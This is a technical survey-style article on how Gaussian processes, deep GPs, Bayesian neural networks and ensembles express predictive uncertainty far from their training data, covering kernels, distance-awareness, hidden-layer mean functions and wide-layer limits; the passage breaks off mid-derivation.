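# Predictive uncertainty of deep Gaussian processes and related deep Bayesian models far from their training data

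## Uncertainty away from the data in a single Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, used in statistics and machine learning to predict an unknown quantity from a limited number of measurements. Each prediction comes with a variance, which under the most common settings is small near the measurements and grows as the input moves away from them. This makes GPs useful for deciding how far to trust a prediction, for instance when an engineer is choosing the next expensive experiment. A deep GP stacks several GPs, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Stacking helps with functions that a single GP fits badly, but it does not by itself guarantee that the variance still grows away from the data. The same doubt applies to Bayesian neural networks, which are closely related to deep GPs. The single GP is the usual baseline for all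 of these models.

### Predicting with a Gaussian process

In the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define a GP as a set of random variables such that every finite subset has a joint Gaussian distribution. The variables here are the function values $f(x)$, one for each input $x$, so the values at any ten inputs follow a ten-dimensional Gaussian. The mean function and the kernel determine the whole distribution. The mean function gives the expected value at each input before any data arrive, and is usually zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$.

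The most popular kernel is the squared exponential, also known as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance of the function at every input. The lengthscale $l$ sets how quickly covariance falls with distance. Function values at inputs one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two lengthscales and 0.01 at three. Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes with Wasserstein-2 Kernels*, leave out the 2 in the exponent's denominator, so for the same kernel their lengthscale is 1.41 times the one used here.

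Now suppose there are $n$ training inputs, with observations $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$ and noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Write $K$ for the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances between the training inputs, and $k_*$ for the vector of covariances between a new input $x_*$ and each of them. Everything is jointly Gaussian, so conditioning on the observations yields another Gaussian, with mean and variance

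$$\bar f_* = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \mathrm{var}(f_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The predictive variance at $x_*$ is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the observations. As $x_*$ moves away from all the training inputs, every entry of $k_*$ shrinks to zero, while the other terms in the mean and variance formulas stay fixed. The mean therefore returns to the prior mean, zero, and the variance to the prior variance, $\sigma_f^2$.

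The predictive variance approaches the prior variance quickly as the input moves away from the data, even when there are many training points. If $r$ is the distance to the nearest training input, the term subtracted from the prior variance is at most $n\sigma_f^4 e^{-r^2/l^2}/\sigma_n^2$, because no eigenvalue of $K+\sigma_n^2 I$ is smaller than $\sigma_n^2$. For example, with a thousand training points, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the predictive variance four lengthscales from the nearest training input is at least 0.988.

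### One observation

The simplest case is a single noiseless observation $y_1$, with a prior variance of 1. The matrix $K$ is then just the number 1, and at distance $d$ from the observation the two formulas reduce to

$$\bar f_* = y_1 e^{-d^2/2l^2}, \qquad \mathrm{var}(f_*) = 1 - e^{-d^2/l^2}$$

| Distance, in lengthscales | Share of $y_1$ left in the mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
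| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | about $2\times10^{-22}$ | $1 - 4\times10^{-44}$ |

Nearly all of the increase in variance happens within two lengthscales of the data. Beyond that, the variance in principle keeps rising forever, but by amounts too small to be useful. In 64-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 a little past six lengthscales, and in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural-network software, a little past four. Inputs ten and a thousand lengthscales away get the same variance. So a GP's variance can distinguish inputs near the data from inputs far from it, but it cannot rank inputs that are all very far away.

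By contrast, in the Bayesian linear regression that Rasmussen and Williams use as an introductory example, the predictive variance grows without limit. It is a quadratic form in the test input, so doubling the input quadruples the variance. This growth comes from the assumption that the function is linear, and it depends on distance from the origin rather than from the data. Without an intercept term, the variance at $x=0$ is zero even if no data were observed there.

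"Far" is also relative to the lengthscale, which users normally estimate from the data. At a new input one unit from the single observation, the variance is practically 1 with $l=0.3$, 0.63 with $l=1$, and only 0.11 with $l=3$. Rasmussen and Williams show the effect on noisy points generated with $l=1$ and a noise level of 0.1. When they force $l=0.3$ and refit the other settings, the noise estimate drops almost to zero and the error bars become much wider between the points. With $l=3$, the noise estimate rises to 0.89, and the fit is a slowly varying curve plus a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observations after averaging over all functions the GP allows, clearly favours the true setting in this example.

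A Gaussian process with several input dimensions can have a separate lengthscale for each. If the training data show no effect of one dimension, fitting may make its lengthscale very long. The variance then barely increases along that dimension, even far from the data in the input's original units.

### What would make the variance useful

To serve as a warning, the variance must rise when the input leaves the data. To compare several unfamiliar inputs, it must also be larger for inputs farther from the data. To serve as an error bar, its size must match the errors. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

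The predictive variance of a single GP with a squared exponential kernel rises away from the data, as it should. It also ranks farther inputs as more uncertain for a couple of lengthscales, after which they tie. The size of the variance is less reliable, because the observed values $y$ do not appear in its formula. With the kernel settings fixed, the variance at a far input is the same however the function behaves there. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) notes that the variance saturates while the error may keep rising. For example, if a function climbs by one unit per lengthscale, then ten lengthscales past the data, a GP with zero prior mean and unit prior variance predicts roughly 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the truth is about ten standard deviations away. The tutorial adds, fairly, that GPs were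 meant for interpolation. Users also tend to plug in a single best estimate of the lengthscale and signal variance, so the error bar leaves out uncertainty about those settings.

A model is calibrated when its error bars are the right size. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) takes this to mean that error is proportional to the stated uncertainty, so a classifier that gives a class a probability of 0.5 is right about half the time. A common score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. ECE does not account for an input's distance from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a predictor that ignores its input and guesses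 according to the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

The same paper supplies the usual definition of distance-awareness. Take a summary $u(x)$ of the model's uncertainty at $x$, such as the predictive variance. The model is input distance-aware if

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\big), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}} \|x-x'\|^2$$

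where $v$ is a monotonic function and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$ is the region the training data come from. In words, uncertainty depends on the average squared distance to the training data and moves in one direction with it. Their standard example of a model with this property is the GP with an RBF kernel, whose variance climbs toward 1.

Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness by treating prediction as a game against nature. The model assigns probabilities to classes, the true class probabilities are the worst possible ones wherever there were no training data, and the model is scored by squared error (the Brier score). The best strategy is to trust the learned prediction inside the training region and give every class equal probability outside it. The argument seems to be good support for uncertainty that rises away from the data. It is weaker support for ranking inputs by their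 distance, since the optimal strategy needs only the probability that an input belongs to the training region, and distance is one way of estimating that. The argument also assumes the worst case. In a longer follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) allow that a pickup truck shown to a classifier trained on trucks is not such a case, and that a non-uniform prediction is then sensible.

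Taken literally, the definition fails even for their own example. With two noiseless observations at $-5l$ and $+5l$, the average squared distance to the data halfway between them is $25l^2$, and the GP's variance there is almost exactly 1. At the right-hand observation, the average squared distance doubles to $50l^2$, but the variance is 0. The 2022 version of the definition averages a general metric instead of a squared norm. With ordinary distance, the average is $5l$ at both locations, so this version still does not reflect the difference in variance.

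Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, measure distance to the nearest reference point, which deals with this example. The reference points are a handful of selected training inputs. They test whether the uncertainty at a randomly drawn location rises, or at least does not fall, as one moves directly away from the nearest reference point. A GP passed at 100% of sampled locations in a two-dimensional problem and at 99.55% in a 100-dimensional one built from face images. Guessing would give about 50%. A constant variance also passes, so the test cannot detect saturation.

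A GP's variance at an input depends on more than the distance to the nearest training point, as it should. With noiseless observations at $0$ and $2l$, the inputs $l$ and $-l$ are both one lengthscale from their nearest neighbour, but $l$ has data on both sides and a variance of 0.35, while $-l$ has a variance of 0.63. Distance-awareness is therefore best read loosely, as uncertainty rising with distance from the training data, because no exact formula in terms of one distance will hold.

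### Noise and lack of data

Uncertainty about a measurement has two sources. One is noise in the measurement itself, which more data will not remove; the literature calls it aleatoric. The other is ignorance of the function, which more data will reduce, and the name for that is epistemic. Writing $\theta$ for the unknown parameters of a model and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, the law of total variance separates them:

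$$\mathrm{var}(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{var}(y \mid x,\theta)] + \mathrm{var}_\theta[\mathbb{E}(y \mid x,\theta)]$$

The first term averages the noise over all plausible parameter values, and the second measures how much the prediction varies across those values. The two are easy to separate in a GP, because the total is the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ plus $\mathrm{var}(f_*)$. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the total far from the data is 1.01, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Where data are dense, most of the total is noise. Only the second term depends on distance from the data, and "predictive variance" means that term alone unless stated otherwise.

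Popescu and colleagues follow earlier work in adding a third category, distributional uncertainty, for inputs from a region with no training data. In a single GP, the variance of $f$ already covers this case.

### Stacking Gaussian processes

The squared exponential kernel depends only on the separation between two inputs, so a single lengthscale applies to the whole input space. A single lengthscale works poorly for a function that is flat in one region and jagged in another, and worse for a function with a jump. A lengthscale short enough to follow the jump makes the error bars much wider between data points everywhere else, and a longer one smooths the jump out.

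Composition gets around this. In the notation of Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, a deep GP is

$$f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_1(x), \qquad f_i = \big[f_i^{(1)}, \dots, f_i^{(H_i)}\big]$$

where each component $f_i^{(j)}$ is an independent GP. The number of layers $L$ is the depth. The number of outputs $H_i$ of a hidden layer is its width. A deep GP of depth 2 and width 1 is thus one random function applied to the output of another, $f_2(f_1(x))$.

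The first function can warp the input so that the second can be simpler. Pleiss and Cunningham fit a two-layer model to noisy data from a step function, and with a hidden layer of width 1 it reproduces the step. The first layer can place inputs on the left of the jump far from those on the right, so a smooth second layer can change from one level to the other between them. The fitted model has little covariance across the jump. A single squared exponential kernel cannot achieve this without also reducing the covariance everywhere else. The advantage fades as the hidden layer widens, and in the limit of infinite width the model becomes a single GP.

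A single GP with a commonly used kernel also tends to generalise poorly on high-dimensional inputs, because the kernel cannot adapt to the simpler structure that usually underlies such data (Liu et al., 2022). The remedies Liu et al. list include deep GPs and neural networks that extract features for a GP.

Adding the second layer makes exact inference impossible. If the hidden values $h_i = f_1(x_i)$ were known, the formulas for the single GP would apply with $h_i$ in place of $x_i$. Because they are not observed, the model has to average over every configuration of hidden values that fits the data. The posterior probability of a configuration is proportional to its Gaussian prior times the Gaussian density of $y$ with covariance $K_2 + \sigma_n^2 I$, where $K_2$ is the second layer's kernel matrix. The hidden values appear inside the exponentials of $K_2$, and the density requires the inverse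 and determinant of this covariance matrix, so the resulting integral has no closed form. Each extra layer adds another integral like it. Practitioners therefore use approximations, most often variational methods (which search a simpler family of distributions for one close to the posterior) and inducing points, a small set of learned pseudo-inputs that replaces the full training set.

Two neural-network methods are the main comparisons for deep GPs. A Bayesian neural network places a prior distribution over its weights, updates it with the data and averages predictions over the posterior. A deep ensemble pools the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights.

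Pleiss and Cunningham explain that Bayesian feed-forward networks are a degenerate kind of deep GP. A hidden unit in a network contributes one basis function to the next layer, whereas a hidden unit in a deep GP can contribute infinitely many.

In regression, each member of an ensemble usually outputs its own mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$. By the law of total variance, with ensemble members in place of parameter values, the pooled variance is the average of the $\sigma_j^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_j$. The second part is large only where the members disagree, and they need not disagree far from the data. Liu and colleagues warn that if every member is confident there, the ensemble will be too. In Ataei and colleagues' test on ensembles of five spline networks, the uncertainty rose away from the nearest reference point at between 45% and 53% of the sampled locations, no better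 than chance. Spline networks are an unusual architecture, so the exact figures may not carry over to standard ones.

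## How a hidden layer passes on or loses the signal that an input is far away

In a deep GP of depth 2, the second layer depends on the input $x$ only through the hidden value $h$ that the first layer produces. So if an input far from the training data is mapped to the same hidden value as some training inputs, the second layer's own variance is small there, just as it is for the training data. The first layer's uncertainty about $h$ is then the only remaining signal that the input is far away, and how much of it reaches the output depends on the function the second layer has learned.

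### Where a far input lands

Suppose the hidden layer has width 1, a zero mean function and signal variance $s_1^2$. The single-GP formulas apply to the first layer, so at an input far from the training data, the hidden value is a draw from $\mathcal{N}(0, s_1^2)$.

The hidden values of training inputs have the same prior as those of far inputs, so most of them also lie within two or three $s_1$ of zero. The first layer is far less certain about $h$ at a far input than at a training input, but a single sampled value of $h$ does not indicate which kind of input produced it. Researchers use the term feature collapse for the general problem of distinct inputs ending up with nearly the same hidden features.

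For example, let $s_1 = 1$ and suppose the training inputs have hidden values from $-2.5$ to $2.5$, spaced a quarter of a second-layer lengthscale apart. The hidden value drawn for a far input falls inside this range 98.8% of the time. It is then at most an eighth of a lengthscale from some training value, and one noiseless observation that close reduces the second layer's variance to below 2% of its prior value.

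Popescu and colleagues trace an input at $-7.5$, well outside the training data, through a deep GP with two hidden layers fitted to a toy regression problem. The first layer gives this input a high variance. However, the hidden values sampled for it fall among those of the training inputs, which lie between $-2.5$ and $2.5$, and by the final layer the part of its variance that measures distance from the inducing points is close to zero.

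The signal can survive if training leaves a gap around zero in the first layer's outputs. In binary classification, the first layer may map one class well above zero and the other well below it. A far input then lands, on average, in that gap, where the second layer's variance can be high. Popescu and colleagues caution that training does not guarantee this arrangement.

### The variance at the output

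Write $\mu_2(h)$ and $v_2(h)$ for the second layer's mean and variance at a hidden value $h$, after fitting. Given $h$, the expected square of the output is $v_2(h) + \mu_2(h)^2$. Averaging over $h$ and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

$$\mathrm{var}(f_*) = \mathbb{E}_h[v_2(h)] + \mathbb{E}_h[\mu_2(h)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_h[\mu_2(h)]\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}_h[v_2(h)] + \mathrm{var}_h[\mu_2(h)]$$

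This is the law of total variance again, with the hidden value $h$ in place of the unknown parameters. $\mathbb{E}_h[v_2(h)]$ is the second layer's own variance, averaged over the hidden values the input might map to, and $\mathrm{var}_h[\mu_2(h)]$ is the variance of the second layer's mean across those values. The formula requires the second layer's function to be independent of $h$. This holds at a far input because the data constrain only the first layer's values at the training inputs, and its value at the far input has no covariance with those.

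In practice, software estimates the formula by sampling. Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, draw several values of $h$ for each test input and average the resulting Gaussians. With only one draw, the prediction is a single Gaussian with variance $v_2(h)$, and $\mathrm{var}_h[\mu_2(h)]$ is missing. At a far input with a zero-mean hidden layer, the missing term is nearly all of the variance.

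When $h$ varies only a little around its mean $\bar h$, a Taylor expansion gives a simpler expression. Let $V$ be the variance of $h$. Replacing $\mu_2$ by its tangent line at $\bar h$ gives a variance of $V\mu_2'(\bar h)^2$, and replacing $v_2$ by a parabola gives an average of $v_2(\bar h) + \tfrac12 V v_2''(\bar h)$. Together,

$$\mathrm{var}(f_*) \approx v_2(\bar h) + V\left[\mu_2'(\bar h)^2 + \tfrac12 v_2''(\bar h)\right]$$

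Ustyuzhaninov, Bodin and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes*, linearise the random function itself and arrive at the same form without the factor of one half. They point out that the curvature $v_2''$ is the only term that can be negative, so uncertainty about $h$ can lower the output variance. Their example is a second layer with a single inducing point, whose value is 0, and an input far from it. With a unit lengthscale and unit prior variance, an input at exactly $h=3$, three lengthscales from the point, has an output variance of 0.9999. If $h$ instead has mean 3 and variance 4, the output variance drops to 0.88, because some draws of $h$ land near the inducing point.

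Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues consider this rare for training inputs, because it happens only when the inducing points are placed so badly that the model fits the data poorly. Their argument does not apply to inputs far from the training data, because fitting the data does not require inducing points to cover the places where those inputs are mapped.

### A condition on the slope

Popescu and colleagues use the approximation to ask when a far input has a higher output variance than an input from the training region. Their Proposition 3.1 assumes that:

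- the far input has first-layer mean 0 and variance $s_1^2$;
- the familiar input has first-layer mean $M$ and a variance $V$ no larger than $s_1^2$;
- the second layer's inducing points are evenly spaced from $-3s_1$ to $3s_1$, with equal uncertainty about the function's value at each.

The even spacing makes $v_2(0)$ and $v_2(M)$ roughly equal, so they cancel. Popescu and colleagues also drop the curvature term, since Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found numerically that it shrinks as the number of inducing points grows. Only the slopes remain, and the far input has the higher variance if

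$$\frac{\mu_2'(M)^2}{\mu_2'(0)^2} \le \frac{s_1^2}{V}$$

If the first layer's variance at the familiar input is a hundredth of $s_1^2$, the condition holds as long as the learned function is no more than ten times steeper at $M$ than at zero. So a low first-layer variance at the familiar input makes the condition easy to meet, unless the learned function is nearly flat at zero. In the toy regression problem of Popescu and colleagues, the slope at zero was large and the total variance was higher for far inputs, but they note that nothing in training ensures this.

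The condition depends on the slope at one point, but the draws for a far input range over the whole hidden space. For example, if $h$ is drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and $v_2$ is negligible everywhere, the exact variance is $\tfrac12(1-e^{-2}) \approx 0.43$ for a sine and $\tfrac12(1+e^{-2}) - e^{-1} \approx 0.20$ for a cosine.

| Learned function $\mu_2(h)$ | Output variance | Slope approximation |
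|---|---|---|
| $\sin(0.3h)$ | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| $\sin(h)$ | 0.43 | 1 |
| $\sin(3h)$ | 0.50 | 9 |
| $\cos(h)$ | 0.20 | 0 |

The approximation is good only for the slowest function. It overstates the variance of $\sin(h)$ by a factor of more than two and gives zero variance for $\cos(h)$, which is flat at $h = 0$ but not nearby. The cosine would be a failure under Proposition 3.1, since the proposition's left-hand side is infinite. Yet the cosine's actual variance of 0.20 is well above what a training input would get from a confident first layer. With $V = 0.01$, even the steepest part of the cosine produces a variance of only about 0.01.

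If the second layer's prior variance doubled and the learned function stayed the same, a far input would still get the table's 0.43 or 0.20. The spread of the learned function over hidden space determines the far variance, which is bounded because a quantity confined to an interval has a variance of at most a quarter of the interval's squared length. If the learned function's values lie between $-1$ and $1$, the far standard deviation is at most 1, plus whatever $v_2$ contributes. That is a plausible error bar if the outputs far away resemble those in the training set. If the true function keeps increasing, the error bar is too small, as it also was for the single GP.

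At an input far from the training data, a deep GP's mean does not always return to 0, unlike a single GP's. The mean there is the average of the learned function over $\mathcal{N}(0, s_1^2)$, which is 0 for the sine but 0.61 for the cosine.

The output variance need not rise steadily with distance either. Suppose the first layer has unit lengthscale and signal variance and a single noiseless observation, $h = \pi/2$, and the second layer has learned $\cos(h)$. As the input moves away from the observation, the mean of $h$ falls from $\pi/2$ to 0 and its variance rises from 0 to 1. The output variance is 0.17 at half a lengthscale, 0.28 at one and 0.21 at two, and then settles at 0.20. The model is therefore more uncertain one lengthscale from the data than a hundred lengthscales away, because the cosine is steep near $\pi/2$ and flat near 0, where the hidden values of distant inputs are centred.

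### Mean functions that keep the input's position

A hidden layer can lose the signal that an input is far away if it has a zero mean function, which maps every far input to the centre of hidden space. Salimbeni and Deisenroth consider this mean function inappropriate for the inner layers because each layer then maps many different inputs to the same value.

A layer folds its input back on itself where its slope changes sign. *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* (Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues, 2014) shows that the slope of a GP with a squared exponential kernel has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_1/l_1$, where $l_1$ is the lengthscale. The slope is therefore as likely to be negative as positive. If the mean function is the identity, the layer computes $h = x + g(x)$, where $g$ is a zero-mean GP, and the slope has mean 1. The slope is then negative 16%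 of the time if $s_1 = l_1$, and about 0.1% of the time if $l_1 = 3s_1$.

For far inputs, the position of the hidden value matters more than whether the layer folds the input space. The GP $g$ reverts to its prior, so the hidden value of a far input $x$ is a draw from $\mathcal{N}(x, s_1^2)$. The hidden values of the training inputs stay within a few $s_1$ of the inputs themselves. When $x$ is many second-layer lengthscales and many $s_1$ away from all of those hidden values, $v_2$ is at its prior value $s_2^2$ for practically every draw. Salimbeni and Deisenroth change the mean function only in the inner layers, so the last layer's mean returns to zero. The model then behaves like a single GP, with variance $s_2^2$ far from the data.

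Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take over a requirement from Liu and colleagues' work on distance-awareness: distances between hidden values should track distances between inputs. The two mean functions differ sharply on this. For two inputs a distance $d$ apart, the expected squared distance between their hidden values, before any data arrive, is $2s_1^2(1 - e^{-d^2/2l_1^2})$ with a zero mean function, and the identity adds $d^2$ to this. With one input dimension and $s_1 = l_1 = 1$:

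| Distance between the inputs | Zero mean | Identity mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 10.98 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 102 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 10,002 |

Close to the data, a deep GP with an identity mean registers distance less sharply than a single GP does. Suppose the training inputs end at $-5$, the first layer maps $-5$ to itself, and the second layer has unit lengthscale and prior variance. The first layer sends an input at $-7.5$ to a value with mean $-7.5$ and standard deviation 1. Counting only the nearest training value, the second layer's variance $v_2$ averages 0.93, compared with 0.998 if the input had landed at exactly $-7.5$. The example of Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues shows the same effect, which fades as the input moves farther out.

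The identity mean function works only when the hidden layer has as many dimensions as the input. For narrower layers, Salimbeni and Deisenroth use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the training inputs vary most. The mean function projects each input onto the top directions, one per hidden dimension, and discards its components along the others.

A PCA mean function preserves a displacement along a direction that PCA keeps, as the identity does, but its output doesn't change when the input moves along a discarded direction. For example, suppose a machine has two sensors, and during training the first varied widely while the second barely moved. With a hidden layer of width 1, PCA keeps the first sensor and drops the second. If the second sensor then jumps to an extreme reading, the layer's output is, on average, the value the mean function gives an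 ordinary input with the same first reading. This seems a poor choice for detecting faults, because normal operation varies least along the discarded directions, and a departure there is often the clearest sign that something is wrong.

Two things reduce the loss. First, the first layer's variance at such an input is still $s_1^2$, so the output variance still includes the variation of the learned function within about $s_1$ of the landing point, as in the zero-mean case but with a different centre. Second, most displacements have some component outside the discarded directions. If PCA keeps 5 dimensions of a 28-by-28-pixel image, it keeps on average 5/784 of the squared length of a displacement in a random direction. The distance shrinks by a factor of about 12, so an extremely far input still appears far away, but a moderately far one can easily appear close to the training data.

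Popescu and colleagues show the effect on "banana", a two-dimensional classification dataset with two curved classes. They trained a deep GP with PCA mean functions, two hidden layers and 10 inducing points, and mapped the variance that comes from distance to the inducing points. Regions of low variance followed the direction of the PCA projection and stretched widely into parts of the plane with no data. In the same test, the projection only slightly influenced the last layer of their own model, whose Wasserstein kernel compares the variances of hidden values as well as their positions.

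The evidence is a set of plots from one small dataset, with no error rate. The plots also leave out $\mathrm{var}_h[\mu_2(h)]$, so they do not show that the total variance was low in the empty regions. But the pattern is the one expected from the geometry. Popescu and colleagues expect no such loss when the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input.

### Feeding the input into every layer

Duvenaud and colleagues keep the input's position in another way, following a suggestion that Radford Neal made in 1995 for Bayesian neural networks. Each layer takes as its input both the previous layer's output and the original $x$:

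$$f^{(1:L)}(x) = f^{(L)}\big(f^{(1:L-1)}(x),\, x\big)$$

The effect on a far input follows from the kernel of the last layer. With a squared exponential kernel on the pair $(h, x)$,

$$k\big((h,x),(h',x')\big) = s_2^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|h-h'\|^2 + \|x-x'\|^2}{2w^2}\right) \le s_2^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

The covariance between two inputs cannot exceed what a plain kernel on $x$ would give, whatever the hidden layers compute. Far from the training data, the covariances with all training inputs go to zero, so the last layer's variance returns to $s_2^2$ and its mean to zero. This holds both before and after training because it depends only on the form of the kernel. It also holds with inducing points, as long as the $x$ part of each one stays near the data.

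The guarantee depends on $w$. If the model has a separate lengthscale for each coordinate, training may increase the lengthscales on $x$ until the connection has little effect.

The variance at a far input also depends on how the kernel combines $h$ and $x$. *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Perlino, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2026) studies deep GPs in which a layer can have several inputs, and distinguishes multiplying their kernels from adding them. The squared exponential kernel on the pair $(h, x)$ is a product of a kernel on $h$ and a kernel on $x$. With a sum, the last layer's function is a function of $h$ plus an independent function of $x$. Only the function of $x$ reverts to its prior at a far input, so the total variance there is at least the prior variance of that function, but the variance of the function of $h$ can remain too small.

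Input connections also help in the hidden layers. Duvenaud and colleagues study a simplified case in which every layer is a fixed feature map, so that the whole stack amounts to one kernel. Without input connections, the kernel tends to 1 for every pair of inputs as layers accumulate, which leaves only constant functions. With them, it tends to a limit $k$ that satisfies

$$k - \log k = 1 + \tfrac12 \|x-x'\|^2$$

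The numerical solution gives a correlation of 0.30 at distance 1 and 0.05 at distance 2. Both are less than half the values for a squared exponential kernel with unit lengthscale. Inputs therefore become unfamiliar at a shorter distance from the training data than in a single GP.

For deep GPs with random layers, *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) bounds the expected squared distance between two inputs' hidden values. Without input connections, each layer multiplies the bound by a fixed factor, and if that factor is below 1 the hidden values converge as layers are added. With input connections, the bound no longer shrinks to zero, which the paper offers as an intuition for why these connections have a stabilising effect.

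Perlino and colleagues proved that, for any two distinct inputs and any threshold, the distance between their hidden values exceeds the threshold in at least a fixed share of the layers, however deep the model. With a signal variance of 1 and a threshold of 1, that share is at least 26% for inputs one lengthscale apart and at least 48% for inputs very far apart. The guaranteed share stops growing after a few lengthscales, so the theorem ensures that the model can tell two inputs apart but not that it can rank inputs by distance. The theorem concerns the prior, before the model has seen data.

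The drawback of connecting the input is that the hidden layers cannot raise the covariance between two inputs above the bound set by their distance in $x$. They can still lower it, which is enough to separate the two sides of a jump. Suppose a function is flat over a long stretch with few observations. An unconnected hidden layer could map the whole stretch to nearly one value, and the model would then be confident throughout. A connected model must either have wide error bars in the gaps or learn a long lengthscale on $x$, and a longer lengthscale means that an input must be farther away before the variance rises.

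## What width does to uncertainty

With a hidden layer of width 1, the second layer can give a far input a low variance because the input's single hidden value can be close to those of the training inputs. Each extra hidden dimension makes this less likely. Suppose the hidden layer has a zero mean function and unit signal variance, and define the distance between two hidden vectors as the root-mean-square difference between their coordinates. Before training, the hidden vectors of a far input and a given training input are within 0.25 of each other 14% of the time at width 1, and less than one time in a million at width 10.

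Width therefore makes inputs far from the training data easier to recognise, but it also makes the model less able to adapt to its data. In the limit of infinite width, a deep GP becomes a single GP with an unusual kernel.

### Why a wide deep GP becomes a single GP

Pleiss and Cunningham prove the convergence by examining the model's covariance with the hidden values fixed. In a deep GP of depth 2, let $h$ and $h'$ be the hidden vectors of two inputs $x$ and $x'$. Given these vectors, the two outputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $k_2(h,h')$. The outputs are non-Gaussian overall only because this covariance varies with the random hidden vectors, so if it stops varying, the model is a GP.

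For a squared exponential kernel with unit variance, scaled by the width $H$ of the hidden layer,

$$k_2(h,h') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2l^2}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}(h_j-h'_j)^2\right)$$

The hidden dimensions are independent GPs, so the sum divided by $H$ is an average of $H$ independent terms. If the first layer also has a unit-variance kernel $k_1$, each difference $h_j - h'_j$ has mean 0 and variance $2(1-k_1(x,x'))$. By the law of large numbers, the average converges to that variance as $H$ grows, and $k_2(h,h')$ converges to a fixed number.

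The proof assumes that the kernel divides by $H$, as above. Without the division, the covariance between any two distinct inputs would shrink toward zero as the layer widened, and the limit would be pure noise. For inputs one first-layer lengthscale apart and $l=1$, the covariance would average 0.003 at width 20. Dividing by $H$ is equivalent to scaling the second layer's lengthscale by $\sqrt H$, so a model that learns its lengthscale can reach the same regime without the explicit division.

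For deeper models, the proof also assumes that the layers widen one after another, starting from the input. By the time a later layer widens, the layers before it amount to a GP, so the same argument applies again. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, had used this assumption to extend Radford Neal's 1990s result from networks with one hidden layer to deep networks. They also gave a second derivation, for networks with Gaussian weights, that does not depend on the order in which the layers widen.

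How wide a layer must be before the limit is a good description is a separate matter. For neural networks, *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) notes that the rate of convergence in width is less developed than the qualitative result. For the deep GP above, the average covariance has an exact formula at any width:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[k_2(h,h')\big] = \left(1+\frac{2\,(1-k_1(x,x'))}{H\,l^2}\right)^{-H/2}$$

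The spread of $k_2(h,h')$ around this average follows from the same integral. For two inputs very far apart, with $l=1$:

| Width | Average covariance | Standard deviation of the covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| infinite | 0.37 | 0 |

The average is close to its limit by width 10. The spread shrinks much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt H$.

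### The limiting kernel does not fade to zero

The kernel of the infinitely wide model is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1-k_1(x,x')}{l^2}\right)$$

As the two inputs move apart, $k_1$ goes to 0 and $k$ goes to $c = \exp(-1/l^2)$, which is 0.37 when $l=1$. Function values under this model are therefore positively correlated no matter how far apart the inputs are.

A random function with this kernel is the sum of a random constant with variance $c$ and an independent random function with covariance $k - c = c\,(e^{k_1/l^2}-1)$. This covariance is a valid kernel because it is a power series in $k_1$ with positive coefficients, and it decays to zero as inputs move apart, like the kernel of an ordinary GP. The non-constant part has variance $1-c$, which is 0.63 when $l=1$.

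Training data at one place are therefore informative about the constant everywhere. Let $\tilde K$ be the matrix of the second part's covariances between training inputs, and $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones. At a far input, the single-GP formula becomes

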